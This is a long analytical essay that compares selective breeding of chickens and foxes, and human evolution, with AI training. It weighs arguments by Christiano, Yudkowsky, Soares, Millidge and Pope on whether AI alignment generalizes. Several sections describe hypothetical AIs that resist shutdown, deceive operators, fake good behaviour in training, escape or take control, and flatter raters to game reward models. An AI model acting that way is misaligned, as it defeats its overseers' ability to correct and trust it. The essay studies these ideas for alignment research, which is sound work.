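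That is growth of about 3.2 per cent a year for 48 years, or about 32,000 darwins, the unit of proportional change that Perreault used for arrowheads and animals. For change measured over 48 years, his fitted lines give about 2,200 darwins for artefacts and 700 for animals. The broilers changed about 15 times as fast as a typical artefact and nearly 50 times as fast as a typical animal population. Much of the change in arrowheads and finches cancels out over time, whereas the chicken breeders kept selecting in one direction. Genetic change can be faster than much cultural change when people choose the parents and the animals breed young.

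Breeders wanted heavier birds that turned feed into meat efficiently, and they got them, but the birds' legs and hearts did not keep up. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, surveyed British flocks at about 40 days old and found that more than a quarter of the birds walked badly and about 3 per cent could hardly walk. Fast growth was one of the main causes, though lighting and diet also affected how well the birds walked. The breeding stock inherit the same appetite as their offspring but have to live much longer, and if they ate freely they would become too heavy to stay healthy and fertile. Farmers therefore ration their food, and the birds are hungry for much of their lives.

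Lame chickens are easy to spot in a shed. The delay in correcting the fault came mainly from the industry's incentives. Farmers were paid for meat, and most broilers went to slaughter at about six weeks, before a weak leg or heart had cost their owners much. Breeding companies later began selecting parents for leg and heart health as well. They select birds in small elite flocks, then breed several more generations to produce enough descendants to stock ordinary farms, so an improvement takes roughly four years to reach those farms.

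### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers have long trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, suspected that breeders were making the problem worse by selecting the hens that individually laid the most eggs.

Suppose nine hens share a cage and a peaceful hen lays 250 eggs a year. A gene variant turns its carrier into a bully, which gets more food and lays 10 extra eggs but costs each of its eight cage-mates 5. If there are k bullies in the cage, the yearly output is

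each bully: 250 + 10 − 5(k − 1)

each peaceful hen: 250 − 5k

A bully lays 15 more eggs than a peaceful hen in the same cage, whatever k is, so a breeder who keeps the best layers will keep the bullies. But each extra bully lays only 10 more eggs than she would if she were peaceful, and the other hens together lay 40 fewer. When all nine hens are bullies, each lays 220 eggs. The breeder has chosen the best layer every time and ends up with 30 fewer eggs per hen, much as the bushes in Sotala's textbook example end up with less fruit after they grow trunks. A peaceful cage produces 2,250 eggs and a cage of bullies 1,980, so a breeder who compares whole cages will breed from the peaceful hens.

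Muir tried this with real hens, starting in 1982. He housed daughters of the same father together and kept or rejected each cage as a group. In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), he reported that yearly deaths fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third, about the same as among unselected hens living alone, where no other hen could peck them. Yearly egg production, counting hens that died, rose from 91 per hen to 237.

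The speed surprised Muir. On a bell curve, a fall from 68 to 8.8 per cent is a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations in one generation, three times the forecast for the foxes. Some of it may have come from differences between years, because his comparison hens lived alone and he could not use them to measure how dangerous a shared cage was in a given year. But deaths from pecking also depend on every hen in the cage. If each of nine hens becomes slightly less aggressive, each has eight less dangerous neighbours, so a small change in each hen can save many lives. The simple form of the breeder's equation leaves this out because it counts only how an animal's own genes affect its own trait.

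Muir changed the criterion for selection, not the speed of breeding. Selecting individual hens faster would only have filled the cages with bullies sooner. This is an example of Hubinger's outer alignment problem, since the breeder wanted a productive flock but selected for productive individuals. Broilers show a similar gap, because a bird can be heavy at six weeks without being healthy. In both cases people could see the harm and choose a better criterion, though it took them decades.

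### Christiano's breeding argument

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is Paul Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity. But he considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training on purpose. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy, and that it supports "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

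He asks what would happen if somebody bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He expects that the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that people show today. If the smartest of the friendly people at each stage ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might fail only at a level of ability very far beyond that of present humans.

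Belyaev was always much cleverer than his foxes. If a programme bred people to be cleverer as well as friendlier, they would eventually become cleverer than its first supervisors, so Christiano has each generation supply the supervisors of the next. He also says that existing training methods do not require good behaviour to survive a sudden leap from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training as ability gradually rises. A breeder who did the same would only have to judge people slightly more able than those already tested.

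The best-known defenders of the comparison with natural selection have said little about the breeding argument. Yudkowsky called Christiano's post as a whole a solid contribution. In 2025 a reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, complained that it contained no answer to the argument. A colleague of theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave his own answer and said that neither of them had endorsed it.

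He answers that selection controls only what the selector can detect. Tigers are bright orange because deer, their prey, cannot easily tell orange from green, and how tigers looked to people made no difference. He likewise expects an AI to satisfy its developers on everything they test and to turn out strange in ways they do not test. He thinks the danger is greater with AI than with dogs, because a dog breeder starts from an animal whose nature is already largely fixed. Even so, breeding pugs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

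The chickens and the snarling fox pups support his point about untested traits. His critic answered that developers also have much finer control than breeders, because they can show a network billions of examples of what they want, while a breeder can only choose among the animals that happen to be born. The critic added that networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their examples, so they don't turn out in just any way that passes the tests. This makes the choice of examples more important, but it doesn't guarantee that the simplest rule is the one the developers intended. Muir already knew which harm he was trying to prevent when he changed his criterion, because he had seen the dead hens.

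### What foxes and hens cannot test

Belyaev's team tested each pup about a dozen times before it was old enough to breed, while inherited changes in temperament could appear only with a new litter, usually once a year. The outer optimizer was therefore faster than the inherited changes it had to correct. In humans, the outer optimizer is slower than the changes, since a custom can spread and disappear within one generation. The fox experiment shows that a patient breeder can control animals that change slowly, but it can't show how a breeder would handle a population that invented new habits every week.

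Foxes and hens learn during their lives, and hens can pick up cannibalistic pecking by watching others. But modern farming keeps them from passing much of what they learn to their young. Commercial chicks hatch in incubators and grow up without adult hens. The fox pups stayed with their mothers for at most two months and had their own cages from three months. Each generation began with new genes and almost none of its parents' experience, so nothing like cumulative culture could develop.

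The animals also don't know what the tests are for. A fox that feared people could have left many descendants by licking the experimenter's hand until the breeding season, but only if it understood that this decided which foxes bred. Foxes don't understand this, so their behaviour in the test is good evidence of how they react to people. Christiano accepts that AI may be different. In the same post he says that, above some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because good results would preserve their influence over the world. If a system does well for that reason, developers learn much less about its motives from its score than Belyaev learned from a fox's. Christiano thinks researchers can study such deception in advance.

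The people in Christiano's thought experiment would have both abilities that foxes lack. Their customs could change many times while the breeders waited to see how the children turned out. What counts as friendly might change too, and so might the gene variants that encourage it, just as the variants associated with large families differ between countries. The people would also know about the breeding programme, or find out. An unfriendly person who wanted children could act kindly for thirty years, and might do it better than a kind person who wasn't trying to be selected.

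Supervisors chosen from the same population would be harder to fool than less able ones. But the arrangement works only if they recognise friendly people correctly from the start, because a good actor whom Christiano's breeders mistook for a friendly person might then choose the next generation's parents. Trut's team could correct a similar mistake. If it bred a nervous fox that it had taken for a tame one, some of the pups the following year were nervous, and the team could leave them out.

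## The argument that AI will repeat the human case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will eventually produce an AI far more capable than any its developers have tested, and that its good behaviour will not survive the change, much as sexual desire stopped leading reliably to children once people had contraception. A fox breeder who mistakes a nervous fox for a tame one can correct the error the following year, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI developers to make a similar mistake and have no chance to correct it.

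### From the 2008 debate to *AGI Ruin*

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts. One of Yudkowsky's, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), is a dialogue set when early humans had achieved little beyond handaxes. The Skeptic has only ever seen natural selection at work, so he expects any improvement in design to take millions of years. The Believer answers that brains are a new kind of optimizer and need not be as slow as natural selection. The Skeptic's reasoning fits all his evidence, but he is wrong. Yudkowsky thought that people who judged the future pace of AI by the pace of human research could be wrong in the same way.

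Hanson expected AI to improve through many separate innovations, which firms would copy and sell to each other, so no single system would pull far ahead. He also expected the first such AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Paul Christiano has since taken over arguing for gradual progress.

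Christiano argued in 2018 that natural selection had not selected our ancestors for technology, so a small change in their brains could have a huge and sudden effect on what they built. AI developers try to make every system useful, so they should find such gains earlier and in weaker forms. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will advance as suddenly as humans did, but it is little help in predicting what a capable AI will want.

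By 2022 that second question had become at least as important to Yudkowsky. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work. Much of the argument concerns whether developers can try again after a failure. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and could start again each time they failed. But if a dangerous system killed everyone, nobody would be left to adjust its weights, so the correction lag would be infinite. Developers therefore have to train it where its mistakes are survivable and hope that the results hold where they are not.

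Yudkowsky also uses AlphaZero to show that AI need not improve at a human pace. The program learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game after about a day. But it improved through training, so in that case the outer optimizer was fast too.

### The premises

Put together from these writings and from Soares's, the argument has five premises:

1. Training rewards results, and an AI could produce the same results in training while pursuing any of several goals.
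2. Some AI will become highly capable in fields far from anything it trained on.
3. Its good behaviour will not carry over to the new situations that follow.
4. Its developers will not correct it in time.
5. An AI that capable, with goals its developers did not intend, would take control from people or kill them.

The human case illustrates the first three premises. Selection for reproduction produced people who wanted food and sex. They reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering, and they used condoms when these became available. The human case offers much less support for the other two premises. Natural selection isn't a deliberate attempt to correct behavior, so its slowness doesn't show what developers could achieve by trying. The fifth premise depends on a separate argument, that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources and avoid interference.

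Two arguments support the third and fourth premises. One is that an AI may improve faster than training can correct it, and the other is that abilities carry over to new situations better than good intentions do.

### Gains from outside training

Soares makes the point about speed in imagined conversations with other alignment researchers. One says every adjustment to the weights teaches the AI a little about how to get things done and a little about what people value, so training should improve both together. Soares answers that many of the AI's gains in ability will come from sources other than these adjustments, in the same way that much of what modern humans can do is in their culture and textbooks rather than their genomes.

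Another imagined researcher wants to train a second system to read the AI's knowledge and report when it begins to consider deception, so that gradient descent can remove the tendency. Soares objects that if the AI made its recent gains without gradient descent, adjusting the weights may not undo the damage quickly. He adds that the second system may stop being able to interpret the first, and compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, making good progress with vision and hunger, and then meeting a species that thinks about topology.

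Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, list some ways this could happen. An AI might write documents for its own later use, search for prompts that improve its performance, or find a general method of learning that works better than gradient descent. We can't infer from the human case how much an AI can gain in these ways between one round of training and the next, so we have to measure it.

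### What the world corrects

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), the post that introduced the sharp left turn, relies mainly on the other line of reasoning. It describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", a low place that things roll into from many starting points. Training on almost any hard task teaches an AI to form accurate beliefs and make workable plans. But a good planner can plan for any goal, and Soares sees nothing comparable that pulls the AI's goal towards what people want.

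Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" at a false belief, because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but not at an unwanted goal that leads to the right behaviour in every test.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at Goodfire AI, gives the example of a model that has learned from flawed training data that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with the digit 2. The model later uses this rule in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. Without a trainer stepping in, the model looks for the error, traces it to the logarithm and redoes the calculation, this time ignoring the rule.

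Suppose that human raters gave slightly better scores to a model that flattered them, and that the model learned to value both being nice and making people depend on it. The model may notice the second desire in its own behaviour, but it has no reason to treat that desire as an error unless it conflicts with something else the model wants. Even then, it might decide to give up being nice instead. People also tend to correct reactions that get in the way of what they want, but not the wants themselves. A student whose heart races during a mathematics test tries to calm down, although the reaction probably helped an ancestor escape from a tiger, while few people try to stop wanting sex that can't produce children.

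A sharp left turn does not require the AI to redesign itself. Soares says in a note that self-improvement is one way it could happen, but points out that humans surpassed the other animals without being able to rebuild their own brains. He has in mind intelligence "general enough to be dangerous".

The two arguments still depend on each other more than this suggests. If people checked everything an AI did and always judged it correctly, their feedback would correct its goals just as the failed bridge simulation corrected its arithmetic. The difference between abilities and goals therefore matters most when nobody is checking, and the AI's speed determines how much can happen in that time. The difference also matters when the checkers are wrong, as raters are when they reward flattery. Faster training doesn't help then, just as faster breeding wouldn't have helped with the hens.

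### The developer whose shutdown training fails

Soares illustrates the problem with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations to pursue objectives that its staff describe in English. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. It also stops them from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting damage. Training them to answer moral questions proves no harder than training them to answer other questions, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

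Then one of the systems becomes capable far outside its training. OpenMind had also taught it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. The system keeps that lesson, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it loses the shutdown lesson, because it can achieve almost nothing once switched off. As it gets better at planning, it sees more clearly how much shutdown would prevent it from doing, and it begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

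The story illustrates Soares's argument but can't be evidence for it, since he decides how it ends. It assumes that OpenMind trained only a habit of accepting shutdown, and that the AI's plans would override this habit. If training had instead produced an AI that wanted people to be able to switch it off, better planning would help it let them do so. Soares doesn't deny that such an AI is possible, but he thinks nobody knows how to make one reliably.

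One reader suggested that even if thinking well about science and pursuing goals single-mindedly have the same underlying structure, an AI might become superhuman at the first long before the second. The reader compared this to matter and energy, which are deeply the same thing, although learning to harness enormous amounts of energy did not teach people to make enormous amounts of matter. If AI is like that, developers could have very capable scientific systems that still don't resist shutdown, and could use them to work on the problem.

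Soares anticipates the complaint that no evidence could count against his view. He says that good answers to moral questions from an AI are weak evidence about whether alignment is hard. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but says an enhanced chimpanzee would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the levels and only hopes to recognise them. A full superintelligence that had stayed aligned would also convince him, but he says it would come too late to affect what he works on.

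He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. It also makes the argument harder to judge, because if he expects models to behave well before the turn, their good behaviour can't show whether his view or a more hopeful one is right.

### Which claims can be tested

Krakovna and colleagues divided the argument into three main claims and two optional ones, which made it easier to test. For each claim, the table lists some evidence developers could collect before any disaster.

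| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI's abilities will carry over to many new fields | Results on tasks unlike those in training |
| 1a (optional). They will do so in all fields at once | Whether scores in different fields rise together |
| 1b (optional). They will do so suddenly | Whether scores jump from one model to the next, or within one model's use |
| 2. Alignment methods that used to work will fail during the change | Whether older methods still work on each new model |
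| 3. People will be unable to prevent or correct this | How fast developers notice and fix smaller failures |

Claims 1 to 1b are the easiest to check, because they are about ability. Developers can check the second claim only on models they already have. A method might work on ten models in a row and fail on the eleventh, though ten successes would still be some evidence for the method if the models had become steadily more capable. Evidence about the model alone can't settle the third claim, because it depends partly on whether people notice the change and make progress in time.

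One author later added that a more widely shared view of AI risk depends only on claims 1 and 3, plus a weaker version of claim 2 in which some methods fail on more powerful systems. So if AI improves smoothly, claim 1b is false, but a slower disaster remains possible. Smooth progress would still help a lot, since developers could study each new problem in a slightly less capable model first.

### The case that alignment generalizes further

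In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion from Soares. Millidge started from a remark in a technical paper that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. A reward model is a network that scores another model's outputs in place of human judges during reinforcement learning. Millidge thinks reward models generalize better because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

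He gives five reasons:

- Developers often get a working reward model by adding a small component to a large network, without much training effort.
- A judge can be cautious and score anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas an agent that has to act under uncertainty needs to handle it in just the right way.
- In mathematics, checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.
- Most human problems, in his view, come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones.
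- Young children know what they like, even in situations that are new to them, long before they can arrange to have it.

Language models also learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, because people constantly write about what they value. A model can therefore learn that people would hate a new plague without learning how to make one.

The fourth reason is the weakest. The traders and planters who enslaved Africans to grow sugar knew what they wanted and could get it, and many of them thought this was acceptable. The first and third reasons are stronger, but they concern the ability to judge. Soares would accept that a capable AI will understand human values very well, as people now understand inclusive genetic fitness, but he doubts that it will act on them.

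Millidge concedes that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of an AI that acts from trained habit rather than explicit planning. He also warns that an AI trained hard against a reward model may find the cases where the model is wrong. Suppose the reward model gives top marks to every excellent plan and to one bad plan in a thousand. If an AI considers 10,000 bad plans and five excellent ones, about ten bad plans and all five excellent ones will get top marks. A plan picked at random from these is bad about two times out of three, even though the reward model scores 99.9 per cent of the bad plans correctly. Millidge's cautious reward model would reduce the problem by marking down unfamiliar plans, but it would also reject some good ones.

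The disagreement is therefore about how an AI's knowledge of human values comes to guide what it does. Millidge gives persuasive reasons to expect an AI to have that knowledge. Soares argues, also persuasively, that natural selection never made the connection, but selection had no way to give the idea of inclusive fitness to an animal that couldn't think about genes. Developers train models that already have concepts such as honesty and harm. This may make the connection much easier to create, and no one tried to create it in the human case.

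### The 2025 book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers grow AIs instead of designing them, and so don't get what they train for. Their main example is again humans. An observer who knew only that our ancestors needed energy would hardly have predicted sucralose, which people value because it tastes sweet without providing energy. The book also makes the point about speed. Much of its middle part is a story about an AI called Sable, which begins to plan its escape during one long run on mathematics problems.

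The philosopher Will MacAskill criticised the analogy in a September 2025 review. He wrote that developers will be trying to make AIs that pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution was not trying to make creatures that would pursue reproduction in them. Developers can watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour. They can also shape a single mind throughout its training and look inside it, at least partly, with interpretability tools, which trace how a network arrives at its outputs.

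MacAskill's points apply most to the third premise, since they all describe ways to make goals carry over. They are good reasons not to predict the outcome of AI training from the human case. They would reassure Yudkowsky only if an AI behaved the same way in tests as it would once it could take control. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised edition of his list, describes a difference between the two as a problem that may not appear until AI reaches dangerous levels of ability.

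Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in her review that the claim that developers will get only one real try seems to depend on a sudden leap in ability, but the book says little about the rapid self-improvement that had been central in 2008. Max Harms of MIRI replied that the argument doesn't require a fast leap. Soares's 2022 post does describe a leap, though not necessarily one caused by self-improvement. Harms is right that abilities could carry over better than good intentions at any speed. But if progress is slow enough, developers get many tries at systems only slightly less capable than the dangerous one. Premise 4 then requires some other support, such as competition between companies or an AI that hides its aims. Quintin Pope's objection, that training has no counterpart to the gap between genes and culture, also concerns speed.

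### Later experiments on how values carry over

AI became far more capable between the 2022 posts and 2026, as the second premise requires. It is much less clear whether the third premise holds, and the evidence from recent models is mixed.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can do equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in other situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give an example involving values. They trained models on documents discussing different principles for the model's conduct, then gave them all identical training in good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. This result supports the first premise, but the method also gives developers a way to influence which values a model learns.

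*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested nine widely used models on a problem like the maze with red doors. Each model is shown a series of choices by one person, in which a deep value always goes together with a superficial feature. For example, the person might always choose the option that avoids harm, which is also always the one in formal language. The test then separates the two to see which the model follows. The models mostly followed the superficial feature. They followed the value less often than chance, even when told to look for it, and larger models were not reliably better. The benchmark measures what a model infers about somebody else's preferences, so it doesn't show directly what happens to the model's own, but it is a reason not to assume that models will pick out the value a trainer had in mind.

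OpenAI has published mixed results on whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents affected its behaviour on tests close to that training, but which kind it had read made little difference in more realistic conversations and tasks. In another experiment, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 other evaluations, including tests of deception and flattery, that differed from the training in subject, task and method of grading. So good behaviour can carry over to fairly different situations, and how far it does seems to depend on the training method.

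Bad behaviour can carry over too. In 2025 the AI researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues found that a model they had trained to write insecure code also became hostile on unrelated subjects. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Evans discussed whether good traits might spread from narrow training in the same way. If they do, then at least in models trained on human writing, goals are less free to vary than Soares's picture suggests, because traits that go together in people would tend to go together in the model.

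Supporters of the argument can reply that people could still check all these models. Evan Hubinger made a similar point, without predicting disaster, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. When training had accidentally produced bad motives, the models had usually written out their reasoning where anyone could read it. He did not think researchers had yet encountered the hard part of the problem.

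The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, said in a talk in December 2025 that some people count alignment failures as evidence but don't count alignment successes. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites each new failure as support for the sharp left turn, because if good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones, so is most bad behaviour.

The Goodfire essay predicts that the problem will grow as developers rely more on long tasks that give an AI a lot of freedom. An engineer can guess fairly well what will earn a high score on a short question. In a task that runs for days, an AI may find ways to score well that the engineer never thought of, and training will reinforce whatever goals led it to them.

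## The objection that gradient descent has no such gap

If training gives a model a bad habit, more training can remove it, provided that the model has not changed too much by itself in the meantime. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that natural selection could not correct humans this way, because a human brain learned about a billion times for each step of selection. He says gradient descent leaves no such gap, so people should not use the human take-off to predict how fast AI will advance.

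### A billion lessons for each step of selection

Pope begins with ordinary animals, which learn all their lives but lose everything they learned when they die. A ewe that has learned to open a gate, for example, doesn't pass the skill on to her lambs. The only lasting change is that some gene variants become slightly more common.

He then estimates how much learning disappears in this way. Suppose that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes about

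2 × 630 million ≈ 1.2 billion

adjustments in the time natural selection takes to make one. Now suppose that people manage to pass on a ten-thousandth of what they learn. Culture then keeps

1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000

adjustments per generation, against one for the genes. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times as fast.

If Pope is right, human brains did not have to change suddenly. They could improve smoothly for a very long time while people made little progress, because each generation started again from nothing. Once people could pass on even a tiny share of what they knew, progress became enormously faster. Pope compares culture to distillation, in which developers train one network on the outputs of another. AI companies do this routinely. For example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 sample answers to teach several smaller models to reason like a large one.

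The factor of 100,000 is an estimate. Pope calls his inputs conservative, but nobody has counted a brain's adjustments or measured what share of them culture preserves. He also treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to one generation of selection. He thinks this undervalues the brain, but it could also overvalue it, because much of what a brain learns in a day is trivial, such as where the keys are, whereas a generation of selection acts on thousands of gene variants across a whole population. The factor would fall to 290, the highest measured ratio between culture and biology, if culture preserved only one in four million of the brain's adjustments.

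Pope's argument requires only that a very large amount of learning was lost before culture began to preserve it, so it doesn't depend on the exact figure.

### Why training wastes less

In an ordinary training run, each step of gradient descent starts from the weights the previous step produced, so nothing in the run corresponds to death. To copy the human case, developers would have to train a learner from scratch for billions of steps, delete it, and start again with one small change to the design based on how well it had done.

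Researchers have tried much milder versions of this. One well-known method trains a network to be a good starting point for further learning. It uses 10 to 40 times as much computing on that further, inner learning as on the outer learning that finds the starting point. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning. Pope infers that a large imbalance between the two levels is inefficient. OpenAI could not feasibly tune GPT-4 by training it repeatedly, so its staff made predictions from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing.

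Companies do usually start a new model from random weights, so what the old one learned seems to be lost, as a person's knowledge is at death. Pope answers that each new model uses many times as much computing as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 per cent of what the new one uses. Even if developers could save everything the old models had learned, they would gain only about a ninth. Humans gained much more by passing on what they learned because almost all of it had previously been lost with each generation.

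Pope lists three things a developer would have to do to repeat the human case by the same mechanism:

- build an inner learner whose own training signal takes no account of what people value
- give it billions of times as much optimizing power as the outer process
- let it run without any supervision

He compares this to a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accidents, since none of them would do that.

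On values, Pope separately argues that ancient and modern people are two training runs of the same design on different data. People living today never learned anything in prehistoric Africa. They grew up with ice cream, and their brains adjusted to the pleasure it gave them. Writers who cite contraception often treat prehistoric Africa as where humans were trained and the modern world as where they are in use, but on Pope's account the difference between ancient and modern people doesn't show that a system will behave differently once its training is over.

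This is a fair correction to the usual story, but if the same design can turn out so differently on new data, developers have to predict the result again each time they change the data.

### One published training run

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to check how much a model can do between two updates of its weights. DeepSeek trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to reason by reinforcement learning alone, mostly on problems in mathematics, programming and science. The run had 10,400 updates. For each update, the model wrote 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 questions. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) until about update 8,200, and up to 65,536 after that.

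A program scored each answer, mainly on whether the final result was correct, and compared it with the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are of the 16 scores. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A is then about 1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. The update makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

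Late in the run, the most text the model could write for one update was

512 × 65,536 ≈ 33.6 million tokens

That is about 1/36 of Pope's 1.2 billion. But the model wrote the 512 answers separately, so none could build on another. The longest chain in which each step could depend on all the earlier ones was a single answer of 65,536 tokens, about 1/18,000 of Pope's figure.

To save time, DeepSeek had a fixed copy of the model write 8,192 answers at once and then made 16 updates from them. One fixed copy could write up to 537 million tokens, nearly half of Pope's figure of 1.2 billion. But that total combines thousands of separate answers, so it is hard to compare with one person's learning. If we likewise add up what a population of 10,000 people learns in a generation, Pope's figure becomes 12 trillion.

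These figures for R1-Zero are upper limits. Guo and colleagues describe reasoning that was hundreds or thousands of tokens long. If each answer were 5,000 tokens long, the model would write about 2.6 million tokens before each update. Writing a token also doesn't change the weights, so its effects are less lasting than those of an adjustment in a brain.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same paper, reports that the run took about 198 hours on 512 specialised chips, an average of 69 seconds per update, or 18 minutes per batch of 16 updates. Over the whole run, the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Pope is right by a wide margin about this run, because although the model's abilities changed very quickly, every lasting change came from the updates themselves, so the outer optimizer could not fall behind.

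Frequent updates still correct only faults that affect the score. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, and 10,400 updates did not fix this because nothing in the score depended on language. For its next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the mixing stayed under control with this reward and got steadily worse without it. The formula for A also does nothing to correct a fault if all 16 answers share it and get the same score, because each r then equals the mean.

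DeepSeek also found that as it trained a model using a reward model for helpfulness, the helpfulness scores kept rising while the trained model's results on programming contests fell. In the final stage of training its next model, DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this kind for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates.

### When one task takes days

A fixed copy of R1-Zero wrote thousands of answers within minutes. Agents can now work on a single task for much longer. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result in AI research. The agent ran training experiments on models of two sizes, moved the work to a second software framework and redesigned its test environment four times, with reviews along the way.

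If developers trained an agent on tasks like this and scored only the outcome, the first score would arrive after ten days, which is longer than R1-Zero's entire training. At the pace of its training, R1-Zero would have gone through about 12,600 updates in that time. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the agent would write 43 million tokens before its score came in. Twenty-eight such agents, reading each other's notes, would together write 1.2 billion tokens.

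| Activity | Amount | Share of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One person learns for a generation (Pope's estimate) | 1.2 billion adjustments | all |
| R1-Zero writes its longest possible answer | 65,536 tokens | 1/18,000 |
| R1-Zero writes all the answers for one update | up to 33.6 million tokens | 1/36 |
| A fixed copy of R1-Zero writes a whole batch | up to 537 million tokens | 1/2.2 |
| One agent works for ten days at 50 tokens a second | 43 million tokens | 1/28 |

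Developers don't have to keep the weights fixed until the slowest task finishes. *MOLT* (2026), which presents a software framework for training agents, describes the usual alternative, in which the software briefly pauses the agents, gives them the latest weights and lets them continue from where they were. A task can therefore begin under one version of the model and end under another. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) measures each token's age, or staleness, by the number of updates since the model wrote it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that some of this staleness builds up while the model is still writing and some while the finished answer waits to be used in training.

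This shortens only one of the two delays. On day six, an agent runs on weights that have been trained on other agents' finished tasks. But its own mistake on day one doesn't affect the weights until somebody scores the task. The agent also still has the plans and notes it wrote on day one, and if one of those plans was bad, the new weights have to be good enough to make the agent abandon it.

Old answers can also damage training. If the model has changed a great deal since it wrote an answer, an update based on that answer may push the weights the wrong way. A common remedy is to multiply each token's influence by

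probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

If a token's probability was 0.4 when the model wrote it and is 0.1 now, the token counts a quarter as much. Solar Open 2's developers leave out tokens whose ratio of current to original probability is too far from 1. In the result that the ten-day agent reproduced, training without a correction collapsed once the answers were too old, but training with one stayed stable.

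Developers therefore have a practical reason, apart from safety, to keep the delay short. But as the corrections improve, developers can tolerate longer delays. Pope's prediction that nobody would build a large gap between the two levels is more likely to hold for short mathematics problems than for agents that work for weeks.

### Two other routes to rapid progress

Pope allows that AI progress could be fast in two ways. AI systems could do AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. An AI could also gather its own training data. To improve at bioengineering, for example, it might run experiments and learn from the results much faster than human scientists do.

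He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human take-off, because AI has no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on. He also expects narrower gains. People became good at so many things by collecting knowledge about each one, so he thinks an AI will need new data from each new field. Developers can study both processes in present systems.

He considers the second route riskier. A model's values depend much more on its data than on its network design, and a model that chooses its own data over many rounds could drift in ways hard to predict. As a simple test, he proposes that researchers combine any method for making a model behave well with any recent advance in ability and check whether the method still works. He expects some problems, but thinks ordinary engineering can fix most of them.

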